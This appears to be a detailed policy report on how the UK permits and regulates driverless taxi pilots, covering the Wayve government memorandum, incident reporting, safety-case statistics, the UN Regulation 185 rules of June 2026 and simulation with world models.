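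Before it grants a permit, the DVSA must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect. In Bristol that would probably mean Avon and Somerset Police, the fire and ambulance services, the city council as highway authority, and National Highways if the taxis used the motorway. The company's incident plan should already set out how emergency crews can stop a car from moving, get inside it, free a trapped passenger and tow the car away. The police cannot veto a permit, but if they raise a problem that the company has not dealt with, the DVSA can delay the permit, attach conditions to it or refuse it.

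Bristol City Council can refuse consent because it licenses the city's taxis. Once the DVSA formally asks for consent, the council has six weeks to answer. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, it counts as having consented. The Act sets no criteria for the decision, so the council could refuse because it expected empty cars to clog the roads around Temple Meads station. A properly reasoned refusal ends the application. The Act gives the company no specific right of appeal, though the company could dispute the decision through the council's own procedures.

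The council cannot attach conditions to its consent, so it has to negotiate any changes to the company's plan, such as keeping the taxis off a particular street, before the DVSA sends the formal request. A small council with no transport specialists may struggle to do this, and if it doesn't answer the request in time, the company gets consent by default.

A taxi service in Bristol would also need South Gloucestershire council's consent to serve Bristol Parkway, one of the city's two main railway stations, because the station is in that council's area. Officials don't expect pilots to cross council boundaries. In London, a single licensing authority, TfL, covers a much larger area.

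If the company later wants forty cars instead of twenty, it needs a change to its permit, and the council must consent again. If the DVSA wants to restrict or suspend the service after a crash, it must notify the council and consider its views, but it can act without the council's agreement.

#### How long the permit lasts

The company would get a pilot permit for about 12 to 18 months. The legal maximum is five years, which the Department for Transport chose to match private hire operators' licences and to give companies time to recover their costs. Of the 136 responses to the consultation question, 52% agreed with five years and 36% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common request was for a limit of a year or less, because the technology was changing so fast. One private hire operator questioned the need for any limit, since water and energy companies hold open-ended licences.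 For now, the shorter pilot permits largely address the concern that five years is too long.

The company can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. If it applies in that window and the DVSA has not decided by the expiry date, the permit continues until there is a decision, up to the five-year limit. With a 12-month permit, the company could apply after six months, so officials might have to judge it on only half a year of driving by a small fleet.

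### Reporting what goes wrong

Once the Bristol taxis were running, the company would have to report incidents under both the special order and the permit. The order covers the driving system. The company must send a first notice of certain safety-related events, including collisions and traffic offences, within 24 hours of learning of them. The exact list of events comes with the order. Other reports are due within 30 days, and officials set a timetable for regular reports in each case. The company must give notice of cyberattacks on the vehicles or the operator within 72 hours and send a report within 30 days.

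The permit has its own 24-hour rule for reporting critical incidents, which covers the whole service. Critical incidents include collisions, fires, failures of safety-critical parts, injuries that need medical attention, safeguarding incidents such as an assault on a passenger, and near misses that could reasonably have led to a crash. For example, if a taxi drove through a red light and a cyclist braked just in time, the company would have 24 hours to report it, even if nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

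Less serious incidents must be reported to the DVSA "without unreasonable delay". These include parking tickets, withdrawal of the service, events likely to attract bad publicity, and a car's failure to reach a "minimum risk condition", meaning a safe state such as a stop at the side of the road when the software can't continue. It is surprising that this failure is classed as less serious, since a driverless car has nobody on board to take over when this last safeguard fails. However, the 24-hour rule would apply if the failure nearly caused a crash.

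The company must keep records of safety incidents for at least three years and make them available to victims where data protection law allows. It must also give investigators the relevant data, and it risks losing the special order or the permit if it doesn't comply. The Department for Transport also plans to collect information on safety, traffic and the work of remote staff, and to publish some of it.

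These duties are conditions of the order and the permit, so they don't apply to a trial that has neither, such as Wayve's London service. The code of practice only encourages companies running trials to share safety information.

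## The text of 12 May 2026 and what it commits each side to

The Department for Business and Trade has published fewer than 800 words of its memorandum with Wayve: an introduction, three numbered sections and a short general clause. The introduction consists mostly of hopes. The one closest to a target is making Britain "Europe's first market for self-driving services", but it has no date, and neither side would break a commitment if another country got there first.

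### Deployment, growth and standards

In Section 1, the two sides "intend to work together" on a gradual move from tests and pilots to commercial passenger services, alongside carmakers, companies such as Uber, and local authorities. They want these services to fit local transport priorities. The department cannot approve a car or issue a permit, so it can only help with related work.

The most useful promise for Wayve may be that the department "will work with supportive local authorities to unlock further deployment opportunities", guided by Wayve's own deployment plan. A council can block a taxi-like service by refusing consent, so Wayve would benefit from knowing in advance which councils are willing. The word "supportive" suggests that officials mean to help those councils, not to press reluctant ones. The published text doesn't include the deployment plan, so a council cannot check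 whether the plan covers its area.

Section 2 covers research, suppliers, jobs and skills. The research fields are embodied AI (AI that controls a machine in the physical world), simulation, and systems integration (making the software, sensors and vehicle work together). The two sides commit only to "exploring opportunities" in these fields, which a single meeting could satisfy. They also intend to support British suppliers and partnerships with universities and small firms.

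On jobs, Wayve "will continue to create opportunities" in AI, safety engineering and advanced manufacturing, directly and through its suppliers. The two sides published no number of jobs and no starting figure, so Wayve could keep this promise by hiring at its existing rate. The department will talk to other departments about training routes into jobs such as safety engineering.

Section 3 addresses Alex Kendall's 2024 requests to the Lords for government help with exports and international vehicle rules. The two sides intend to work together, and with other departments, to support international standards. The department also commits to promoting "UK AI leadership appropriately in key export markets". It has not named the markets or promised to promote Wayve itself, and officials can decide what "appropriately" means.

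| Undertaking | Who gives it | Wording | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the move from tests and pilots to commercial services | Both | "intend to work together" | Whether services start, but not whether the memorandum helped |
| Share insights from passenger services | Both | "will" | Nothing, unless one side publishes them or officials cite them |
| Work with supportive local authorities on further deployments | Department | "will" | Council papers and freedom of information requests |
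| Advance research in embodied AI, simulation and systems integration | Both | "exploring opportunities" | Joint projects, papers or grants |
| Support British suppliers and partnerships | Both | "intend to collaborate" | Named suppliers and partners |
| Create and promote high-value jobs | Both | "committed to" | Job figures, though with no agreed starting point |
| Create opportunities in AI, safety engineering and advanced manufacturing | Wayve | "will continue to" | Wayve's British headcount and vacancies |
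| Develop training routes with other departments | Department | "will engage" | New courses or apprenticeships |
| Support the government's plan for advanced manufacturing | Wayve | "committed to" | British factories or suppliers that use its technology |
| Support international standards for automated driving | Both | "intend to work together" | British positions at UN meetings |
| Contribute to harmonised global rules | Wayve | "committed to" | Wayve's work on UN committees |
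| Promote British AI in key export markets | Department | "committed to" | Trade missions and ministerial visits |

Only four of these undertakings use "will". Two are the department's, one is Wayve's and one is joint. Using "will" makes a promise clearer but doesn't make it enforceable.

The general clause at the end records the undertakings as "agreed intentions" that are not legally binding. English courts usually presume that the parties to a business agreement mean it to bind them, so the clause prevents a later argument, although most of these undertakings are probably too vague for a court to enforce. The sentence on public money means only that the memorandum itself promises no funds. Wayve could still win a grant through an ordinary competition, as it did for DriveSafeAI.

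### Gaps in the published version

The published text contains no budget, timetable, numerical target or named project. It also has no expiry date, review date or list of signatories. TaxiPoint's *Britain’s driverless car race takes huge leap as Government backs Wayve deal*, a report for the taxi trade, noted that the announcement gave no deployment timelines, vehicle partners or trial locations.

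The Wayve text is less specific than a memorandum that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published five months earlier with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is so similar in layout and phrasing that officials may have used it as a model for the Wayve text. But the DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months, names a signatory for each side and sets rules for handling shared data. It also specifies that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitive processes, and that neither side intends any activity that could create a conflict of interest in later government purchasing. The published Wayve text has none of these provisions.

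The unabridged version may contain dates or targets that the published text leaves out. The department supplies it on request, but nobody outside the government and the company is publicly known to have obtained it. A journalist, council or rival could also request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Act allows public bodies to withhold information that would damage a company's commercial interests. Until someone publishes the full version, the public cannot tell whether the two sides agreed any dates or targets.

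The memorandum's lack of legal force also mattered when ministers changed in July 2026. That month the government renamed the signing department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall, the two ministers who had praised the memorandum on the day it was signed, both left the government. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that Jonathan Reynolds took over the business brief, while Heidi Alexander stayed at Transport. The change of minister would not have altered a contract. The memorandum did not lapse either, since it has no published end date, but in practice it depends on how much Reynolds wants from it.

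### Three descriptions of one agreement

The published text contains very little of the research agreement on safety assurance, simulation and production-ready vehicles that the UK government's press release would lead readers to expect. Research takes up part of one sentence in Section 2. The introduction mentions safety assurance as a British effort that the collaboration will support, and the text does not mention production-ready vehicles.

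The difference may be due to the abridgement. The introduction refers to "research interests and activities set out in this" memorandum, but the published sections set out hardly any, so the full version probably contains a longer passage or an annex on research. If so, the department advertised the research but left the details out of the public version, and the technical aims are hard to assess from the published text alone.

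The press release also omits that the memorandum is not binding and commits no public money, both of which are in the text. Officials instead called it a "deal" and a "partnership". Kendall's quote refers to "thousands of skilled jobs across the supply chain", but the published text contains no such figure. The release ends by citing £360 billion of investment commitments and 120,000 jobs, but these figures are for the government's whole industrial strategy and are not specific to Wayve.

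News reports mostly followed the press release. LBC's *Wayve agrees partnership with Government to boost self-driving car tech in UK* reported the focus on research, quoted Kyle and Kendall, and mentioned that Waymo planned to offer driverless cars in London the following year. TaxiPoint listed the same research topics as the release. *UK signs self-driving technology agreement with Wayve* (Vimal, 2026), written for readers in the car industry, gave a fuller account. It explained that the agreement was non-binding and unfunded, and that the department would approach councils in line with Wayve's rollout plans. None of the three quoted a critic or a rival company.

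The third description, on the web page that introduces the text, is about trade, exports and investment. Officials probably copied the wording from an older page and changed the name, so it is poor evidence of what the Wayve memorandum is for. The Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding between DBT and UK Export Finance* (2021) introduces an agreement with the government's export credit agency in almost the same words, including the phrase "within their respective remits", which suits two public bodies better than it suits a car software company. The text of the Wayve memorandum mentions exports in only one sentence, in Section 3.

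### The promise to share insights

In the published text, both sides will share insights from "automated passenger service deployments" to inform regulation and best practice. In the press release, only Wayve shares insights, and they come from "real-world trials", which would include test drives with no passengers. The press release also names government and regulators as the recipients, which matters because the department that signed would have to pass anything relevant on to the Department for Transport and its agencies.

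Companies running driverless pilots will already have to report collisions, traffic offences and near misses, so the promise adds little on accidents, but it could add more on ordinary driving. Suppose Wayve's cars often get stuck outside a primary school at pick-up time, waiting for a gap. With no injury or near miss, this would probably not count as a critical incident, but the officials writing the rules for 2027 and the council that manages the street would still want to know about it.

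The memorandum's written intention to share lessons could matter most for a trial like Wayve's London service, to which those reporting duties don't apply. The phrase "automated passenger service" probably still covers such a trial, because permits under the 2024 Act extend to vehicles that a company is still developing to drive themselves.

Wayve can decide what counts as an insight, though, and when to share it. The promise has no schedule, no list of data and no commitment to publish. It lets Wayve leave out embarrassing collisions, which a requirement to report every collision would not allow. Wayve might also present a month in which its safety drivers rarely took over and not mention a worse month before it. The promise may well help officials who already know what to ask for, but it cannot replace mandatory reports as evidence of safety.

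### What followed earlier memoranda with AI companies

An unenforceable agreement can still give a company easier access to officials and help departments coordinate their work. It also shows investors and councils that ministers support the company. Britain had signed similar documents with three AI companies in the 15 months before the Wayve memorandum, with mixed results so far.

Kyle signed the first of these memorandums in February 2025, as technology secretary, with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides said they would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. Within a year the department had selected Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the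 government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic described the assistant as one of the first major outcomes of its work with the department since the signing, and said its engineers would work alongside civil servants. The department said in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that the pilot would start later in 2026.

The memorandum's aim was clearly followed by a project on the same subject, but it is harder to know whether the memorandum caused it. The document was supposed to leave later purchasing decisions unaffected, and the ministry might have chosen Anthropic without it.

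The second memorandum, with OpenAI, has produced fewer visible results. Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it in July 2025, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called its tasks "positive-sounding, but ultimately vague". Valliance, an AI consultancy, later submitted a freedom of information request, and the ministry replied that it had not undertaken any trials under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, said that public trust would erode if the government's flagship partnerships did not produce visible progress. Valliance has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises businesses on adopting AI.

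In April 2026 OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, a plan for data centres in Britain. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* describes the plan as based on the memorandum and lists the places around North Tyneside and Blyth, in north-east England, that would lose out if the pause became permanent.

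OpenAI did not break a promise by pausing its UK data centre. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed only that their work "may include exploring" the company's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses UK Data Centre Due to Energy and Policy Issues*, said the company was still delivering on its commitments to bring advanced AI into public services. That could be true despite the finding about trials, since the memorandum also covers activities such as research on security risks. But outsiders have little way to check, because the memorandum has no milestones.

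The DeepMind memorandum contains firmer offers than Wayve's, such as priority access for British scientists to some of the company's AI tools. But it refers only in general terms to supporting "automated R&D and lab facilities". Google DeepMind (2025) made a checkable commitment to the best-known project, an automated laboratory, in a separate announcement, where it undertook to open its own laboratory for materials research in Britain in 2026. Wayve's target dates for robotaxis and private cars also come from outside the published text of its memorandum.

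The Anthropic example may not be much of a guide to what Wayve can expect. The technology ministry was a potential customer, with a website to improve and staff who could work with the company's engineers. The business department has no comparable project to offer because it doesn't run taxis. It can more easily help by introducing Wayve to foreign governments, talking to councils and bringing other departments into discussions on standards.

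Wayve already had good access to officials. It had discussed the law with the Law Commission for years, and it joined the department's campaign, PAVE UK, along with Uber and Nissan, according to the University of Warwick's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK*. The memorandum therefore probably changed Wayve's access less than it would have for a small or new company. It is also a fairly weak sign of government support, since ministers risked no money on it. The British Business Bank's investment in February was a stronger sign.

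### Does the government favour Wayve?

The government promotes Wayve, owns a small part of it through the bank, and writes the rules for its competitors. City AM reported in February 2026 that Wayve would compete in the British pilots with Waymo and Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of China's Baidu. It also reported that Tesla was testing its own system on British roads. These companies might reasonably worry that officials will listen to Wayve first, or that ministers will find it awkward to approve rules that hurt a company they have called a British success.

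Little published criticism of this kind seems to address the memorandum itself, but parliamentarians have asked about related matters. In March 2026 one asked what ministers and officials had discussed with the British Business Bank about Wayve before the bank's investment became public. Blair McDougall, a junior business minister, replied that ministers and officials had not known the bank was considering an investment until it told the department on 20 February, five days before Wayve announced the funding round. He said later discussions focused on how to announce the investment. On this account, ministers did not direct the bank's money to Wayve, though they soon joined in publicising the investment.

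In June, an MP asked the Department for Transport whether it had assessed competition in the self-driving market and what it was doing to make entry easier. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2026), described the new permit scheme and noted that "major global players" were interested in bringing services to Britain. It did not say whether the department had assessed competition.

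The transport secretary's agencies and local licensing authorities, not the business department, decide who may operate. This is the main reply to the accusation that the government is favouring Wayve. Waymo can apply under the same scheme and has to meet the same safety standard. The published text does not give Wayve an easier test or priority over other applicants.

This is a good answer for individual approvals but less convincing for the rules themselves, because the business department helps deliver the programme that puts the 2024 Act into force, and much of the detailed regulation was still to come when it signed. If Wayve gives officials more information than its rivals do, the rules could unintentionally suit its technology. For instance, officials might learn much more about judging a single neural network than about checking whether a detailed map is up to date. They could reduce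 this risk by collecting the same information from every company in the pilots.

Local consent is a further difficulty. Under the memorandum, an official could contact a council about Wayve's deployment plan some months before Wayve might need that council's agreement to run taxis. The council would be free to refuse, but it relies on central government for some of its funding and might hesitate to turn down a company that a government department had introduced. The restriction to "supportive" authorities limits this problem. The department could limit it further by making the same introductions for other companies, but it has not said in the published text whether it would.

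The July reorganisation also gave the department more influence over Wayve's finances. The department is to have stronger links with the British Business Bank, and it gained the Investment Security Unit, which screens investments for risks to national security, a process Kendall had called slow. The minister responsible for the memorandum is therefore now also responsible for screening that could affect Wayve's future funding. This is a reason to want a safeguard like the one the technology ministry gave in its DeepMind memorandum, though it is not evidence that anyone has acted improperly. The DeepMind clause was about government purchasing, so a similar clause for Wayve would need to cover permits, local consent and investment screening instead.

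## How a learned driver can be shown to be safe, and the UN rules of June 2026

A company that wants to run cars without a safety driver has to show that they drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. This is hard for Wayve because its network learned to drive from examples, so engineers cannot check it by reading through a set of rules, and the worst crashes are too rare to count in a year of road tests. The research aims that ministers announced on 12 May included safety assurance and large-scale simulation, which both address this problem.

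### The careful and competent driver

The phrase comes from the law on human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. A magistrate can apply it without a precise definition, for example by asking whether a careful person would have tried a particular overtaking manoeuvre. Officials who approve a self-driving car, however, have to judge millions of manoeuvres that have not happened yet.

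In 2025 the Department for Transport asked the public and the industry what "careful and competent" should mean for a machine, and no clear definition emerged. People instead listed behaviours such as braking smoothly, anticipating hazards and understanding hand signals, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's consultation on the draft safety principles. The department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous, but liked it more when they learned that it means a higher standard than that of the average driver. One suggested the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

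Some people wanted a numerical safety standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the department decided against one. It expects early fleets to be too small to give a statistically significant answer, and crash risk varies so much between types of road that it is hard to choose a fair comparison. Some police forces have also had trouble recording collisions reliably. RoSPA, the accident prevention charity, had warned that comparing a car with human drivers as a group could hide important differences, because how people drive varies with experience, conditions and impairment.

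The draft therefore describes behaviour in ten principles. Officials at the DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of skills for automated vehicles, and will apply it first to pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter test for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

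The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the argument. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from one driving test, because someone who copes well with roundabouts and parked buses will usually cope with situations the test left out. But a neural network might drive well for weeks and then misread a scene that no person would find difficult. Good behaviour in a test is necessary but reveals little about failures that happen once in millions of miles.

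One of the ten principles could affect Wayve more than most companies. Where developers use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Wayve's network learns partly from recordings of drivers in other countries, but the draft does not make clear whether the principle also covers recordings used in training.

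### How many miles it would take

The most direct test is to drive a long way and count the crashes. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A car that has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash therefore has a true rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, three million miles without a fatal crash would rule out, at that confidence level, a rate above about one per million miles.

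The human rate is far lower than that. Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, according to TRL (2026), a transport research company. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2025* puts motor traffic that year at 342.6 billion vehicle miles. That is about 4.5 deaths per billion miles, or one every 223 million miles. (TRL gives a rate of about four, and the official figure for 2024 was 4.7.) To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a company would need about 668 million miles, three times 223 million, without a death.

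If all 15 cars that Wayve may use in London drove 100 miles every day, together they would cover 547,500 miles a year and take about 1,220 years to reach the target. Doubling the daily mileage would cut this to 610 years. To finish in one year at 100 miles a day, Wayve would need about 18,300 cars.

The answer changes a great deal if less serious harm counts too.

| What is counted | Total in 2025 | Average distance between cases | Miles needed with none | Time for 15 cars |
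|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,538 | 223 million miles | 668 million | 1,220 years |
| People killed or seriously injured | 29,918 | 11.5 million miles | 34 million | 63 years |
| All reported casualties | 127,883 | 2.7 million miles | 8 million | 15 years |

These figures treat each casualty as a separate crash and assume that the cars use the same mix of roads as the country's traffic overall. Some crashes kill several people, so the rate of fatal crashes is lower than the rate of deaths. But many crashes involve two vehicles, so the average vehicle is involved in more crashes than the table implies. These errors have opposite effects, and neither is large enough to reduce the estimates from centuries to months.

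Other simplifications make the task look easier than it is. The statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so the benchmark is the average driver. If careful and competent drivers have half the average death rate, the car would need to drive more than 1.3 billion miles without a death. A single death would also raise the original target from 668 million miles to about 1.06 billion, even if the other driver was to blame. Even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of completing 668 million miles without a death.

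The calculation also assumes that nobody is supervising the car. A safety driver who takes over before a collision prevents the event being counted, so miles in Wayve's current London service cannot be used in this way. Retraining is another difficulty, because miles driven by an old version of the network are evidence about a new version only if there is some other reason to think the new one is at least as safe.

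Rates of minor crashes can be compared sooner, but they are weaker evidence about deaths. A self-driving car might rarely bump into the car in front, because it never gets distracted, and still be worse than a person at spotting someone lying in the road. Records of minor crashes are also harder to compare, since a company in a pilot must report every collision, while human drivers may not report a scrape. Even Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025, which the department cites, are less than a tenth of the distance needed to compare deaths. Companies therefore have to combine road miles with other evidence.

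### What the UN regulation requires

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules that rest on this kind of combined evidence. The rules require, "as a general concept", that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Like the British consultation, they set no maximum crash rate. The law firm Sidley Austin noted in its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that it contained no single bright-line measure.

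The forum adopted two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, including the UK, whose authorities approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar content and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Japan's representative said both rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

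#### Safety management and the safety case

A safety management system is the processes a company uses to find and control risks. It covers who can stop a release, how staff report a near miss, and how engineers decide that a fault is fixed. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation requires auditors to check this system, which must cover the technology from design to retirement. An audit can show that a company is careful, but not that its network will brake in a specific situation, such as when a child is in the road.

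The safety case has to make that connection, using claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the car will avoid hitting people who step out from behind parked vans, wherever a careful driver could have avoided them. The argument could divide this into smaller claims: the cameras detect the person in time, the software responds, the brakes are strong enough, and the car slows where parked vehicles block its view. The company would support each one with evidence, such as recordings from London streets, simulated scenes and track tests with a moving dummy. An assessor can look for gaps, such as tests that used only adult-sized dummies or took place only in daylight.

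This argument is harder to make for a single network, which has no perception module to test on its own. Wayve needs to rely more on what the whole car does in many different scenes, which makes simulation more important to its safety case.

#### Three places to test

The regulation combines virtual, track and road tests because each has a different weakness. Road tests are realistic, but they rarely include dangerous events, and nobody can repeat one exactly. On a track, engineers can stage the same near-collision twenty times, but with foam dummies and few other road users. Simulation can include thousands of dangerous scenes at no risk to anyone, but the scenes may be inaccurate.

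Companies therefore have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. In Britain's pilots, the Department for Transport already requires virtual testing to be suitable for its purpose, and assessors use the relevant section of the draft UN regulation to judge whether it is.

#### Monitoring after release

The company must keep monitoring its cars once they are in use and report on their performance, and each car must record safety data. This compensates for the shortage of evidence before release, because a fleet of thousands will soon cover distances that no trial could. But it also means that some dangerous faults will be discovered only on public roads, with passengers on board.

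Regulators would like to spot such faults before anybody gets hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs such as following too closely, using recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random normal drive, the measure would rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time.

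Such measures could produce results within weeks, since close following is far more common than crashing. But separating known crashes from ordinary driving is easier than predicting how often a fleet will crash. Software may also fail in ways that a distance measure does not detect, such as treating a closed lane as open.

#### Two ways to define a careful driver

The UK has helped decide how companies should apply the competent and careful standard. On 31 May 2026, three and a half weeks before the vote, it proposed guidance under which manufacturers should explain how they interpret the standard, taking account of national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, a company could use a reference driver or a list of behaviours. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a revised text from July adds that no approach is presumed better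 than another and that companies may combine several.

A reference driver is a simple mathematical model of a human driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. If the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, the car travels about 10 metres before it starts to brake. With hard braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, it needs another 12 metres to stop. The total is 22 metres, so a self-driving car that hits the pedestrian has done worse than the standard. If the pedestrian had stepped out 15 metres ahead, the model driver would have hit them too, and the company could argue that the crash was unavoidable.

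The result is clear and repeatable, but it depends on what the model leaves out. Outside a school at half past three, a careful person would already have slowed to 20 mph, and at that speed the same reactions and brakes would stop the car in about 12 metres. A car judged against a model that only reacts would be excused for a collision that a careful driver would have avoided. A list of behaviours can include slowing down near schools, but assessors have to decide how much slowing is enough. Letting companies choose their own method is reasonable while nobody knows which works best, but it makes their safety cases harder to compare.

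### When the rules take effect, and where Britain stands

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A successful objection looks unlikely because the European Union, Japan and the UK all support the regulation. UN News had reported an earlier date in June, saying the regulation would take effect in about a month.

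A country can also accept the regulation but notify the UN that it does not intend to apply it from that date. The British government had not adopted the regulation when the Department for Transport published its pilot guidance in March, and the department warned that its position might change. By June the department favoured aligning with the regulation and planned to check self-driving cars against it when approving new models. Ministers would then decide separately, under the 2024 Act, whether a car can drive itself safely and legally on British roads.

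The wish to align with the UN rules also affected how safe Britain will require the cars to be. Some people had told the department that matching a careful and competent driver was too low a standard for a machine. It replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that going beyond the UN text would place extra demands on developers and delay the benefits. The department chose to keep this standard, although the 2024 Act would allow a higher one.

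Assessors in Britain already apply the draft regulation to pilot schemes, before it takes effect. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, expects Britain to be among the first countries to put the rules into practice. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he called the safety case and learning from deployments a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. Khastgir knows the text well but is not a neutral judge of it, because his group's research contributed to it and his university was Wayve's partner on DriveSafeAI.

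#### Unfinished questions about end-to-end learning

The regulation is meant to suit any technology, but it leaves open how to assess a car driven by a single network. Japan raised this in a paper at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. It described the familiar advantages of such systems and the difficulty of seeing how they make decisions. It also warned that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, which would hamper accident investigators. Japan proposed that countries first agree on the problems, next discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules.

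The group in charge of the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. The agenda for its first meeting, in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, includes end-to-end systems and the assessment of careful driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance on interpreting the present text is not due for adoption until March 2027, after the regulation takes effect. Some of these questions may therefore have to be settled case by case in the first British pilots.

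Two other proposals from October could matter to Wayve. In one, the Netherlands suggested regulating AI through a company's processes for handling data, developing models and controlling changes, so that each updated model would not need a new approval. This would suit a company that retrains its whole network, but it would also mean relying on those processes to detect when a new version is worse.

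The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency looked at whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, as they already do for parts such as tyres and lights. A supplier like Wayve, which wants to sell the same software to several carmakers, could then avoid repeating the whole assessment for each model. The British paper also lists difficulties: some requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, one company might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility could be unclear.

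British officials have also pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements lack instructions for assessing them, and that some of its assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement. Another UK paper suggests that new rules may be needed for what a car should do when expected help from remote staff does not arrive.

### How a world model makes a test

In an ordinary driving simulator, as in a video game, artists and programmers build the streets, and written rules control the traffic. A world model instead learns from video how driving scenes look and change, then generates new ones. Wayve's first world model, GAIA-1, worked much like a language model. It converted video, text and the car's actions into small units called tokens, and learned to predict the next token. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Wayve had trained it on 4,700 hours of driving in London, and that it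 had grown from one billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, to nine billion within months.

*GAIA-2*, by Russell, Hu and colleagues, describes a different method, which uses two networks. The first compresses video into a much shorter list of numbers. The second is trained to shift random numbers, step by step, towards a list that could have come from a real drive, a technique called flow matching. The first network then turns the result back into video. Engineers can control the video by specifying the car's movements, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. The system covers driving in Britain, the United States and Germany, and generates consistent views from several cameras, so that a van leaving one picture appears in the next.

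The advantage is greatest for rare events. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles and that only 0.064% of those crashes involve hitting a tree. At those rates, a fleet would drive about 840 million miles for each recording of a car hitting a tree. With GAIA-2, engineers can generate such a scene on demand and repeat it in rain or at night.

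Wayve released GAIA-3 in December 2025, mainly for testing. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reported that the company designed it to evaluate end-to-end systems because test tracks cannot reproduce the complexity of real streets. The model has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data from several continents, according to EVMagz. It can generate "what-if" versions of dangerous situations, show how the software copes when a scene looks different, and test the same software on different vehicles. Carmakers will want to test on different vehicles because camera positions vary, with a camera sitting higher on a van than on a hatchback.

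Waymo (2026) also has its own world model, which it uses to prepare its software for events such as a car stopped in a motorway lane or a vehicle making a U-turn. Another version uses less computing power and can run longer scenes.

Simulation could greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and that Wayve wants to show that its car would hit fewer than one in 2,000 of them. By the 3/*n* rule, Wayve would need 6,000 such encounters without a collision, which would take 600 million miles on the road but only 6,000 short scenes in a simulator.

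### How a simulator can mislead

Those 6,000 scenes are useful only if the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. If they always step back when a car approaches, the car could pass every test and still hit people in London. The scenes also have to differ in more than details such as the colour of the parked cars. Six thousand versions of an adult in a dark coat crossing from the left amount to far fewer than 6,000 tests.

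The company also has to know how often each danger occurs. If people step out once every 10,000 miles near a busy station, a failure rate of one in 2,000 means a collision every 20 million miles there, instead of every 200 million. The company can use a simulator to test how the car responds to a pedestrian, but it has to measure the frequency on real streets.

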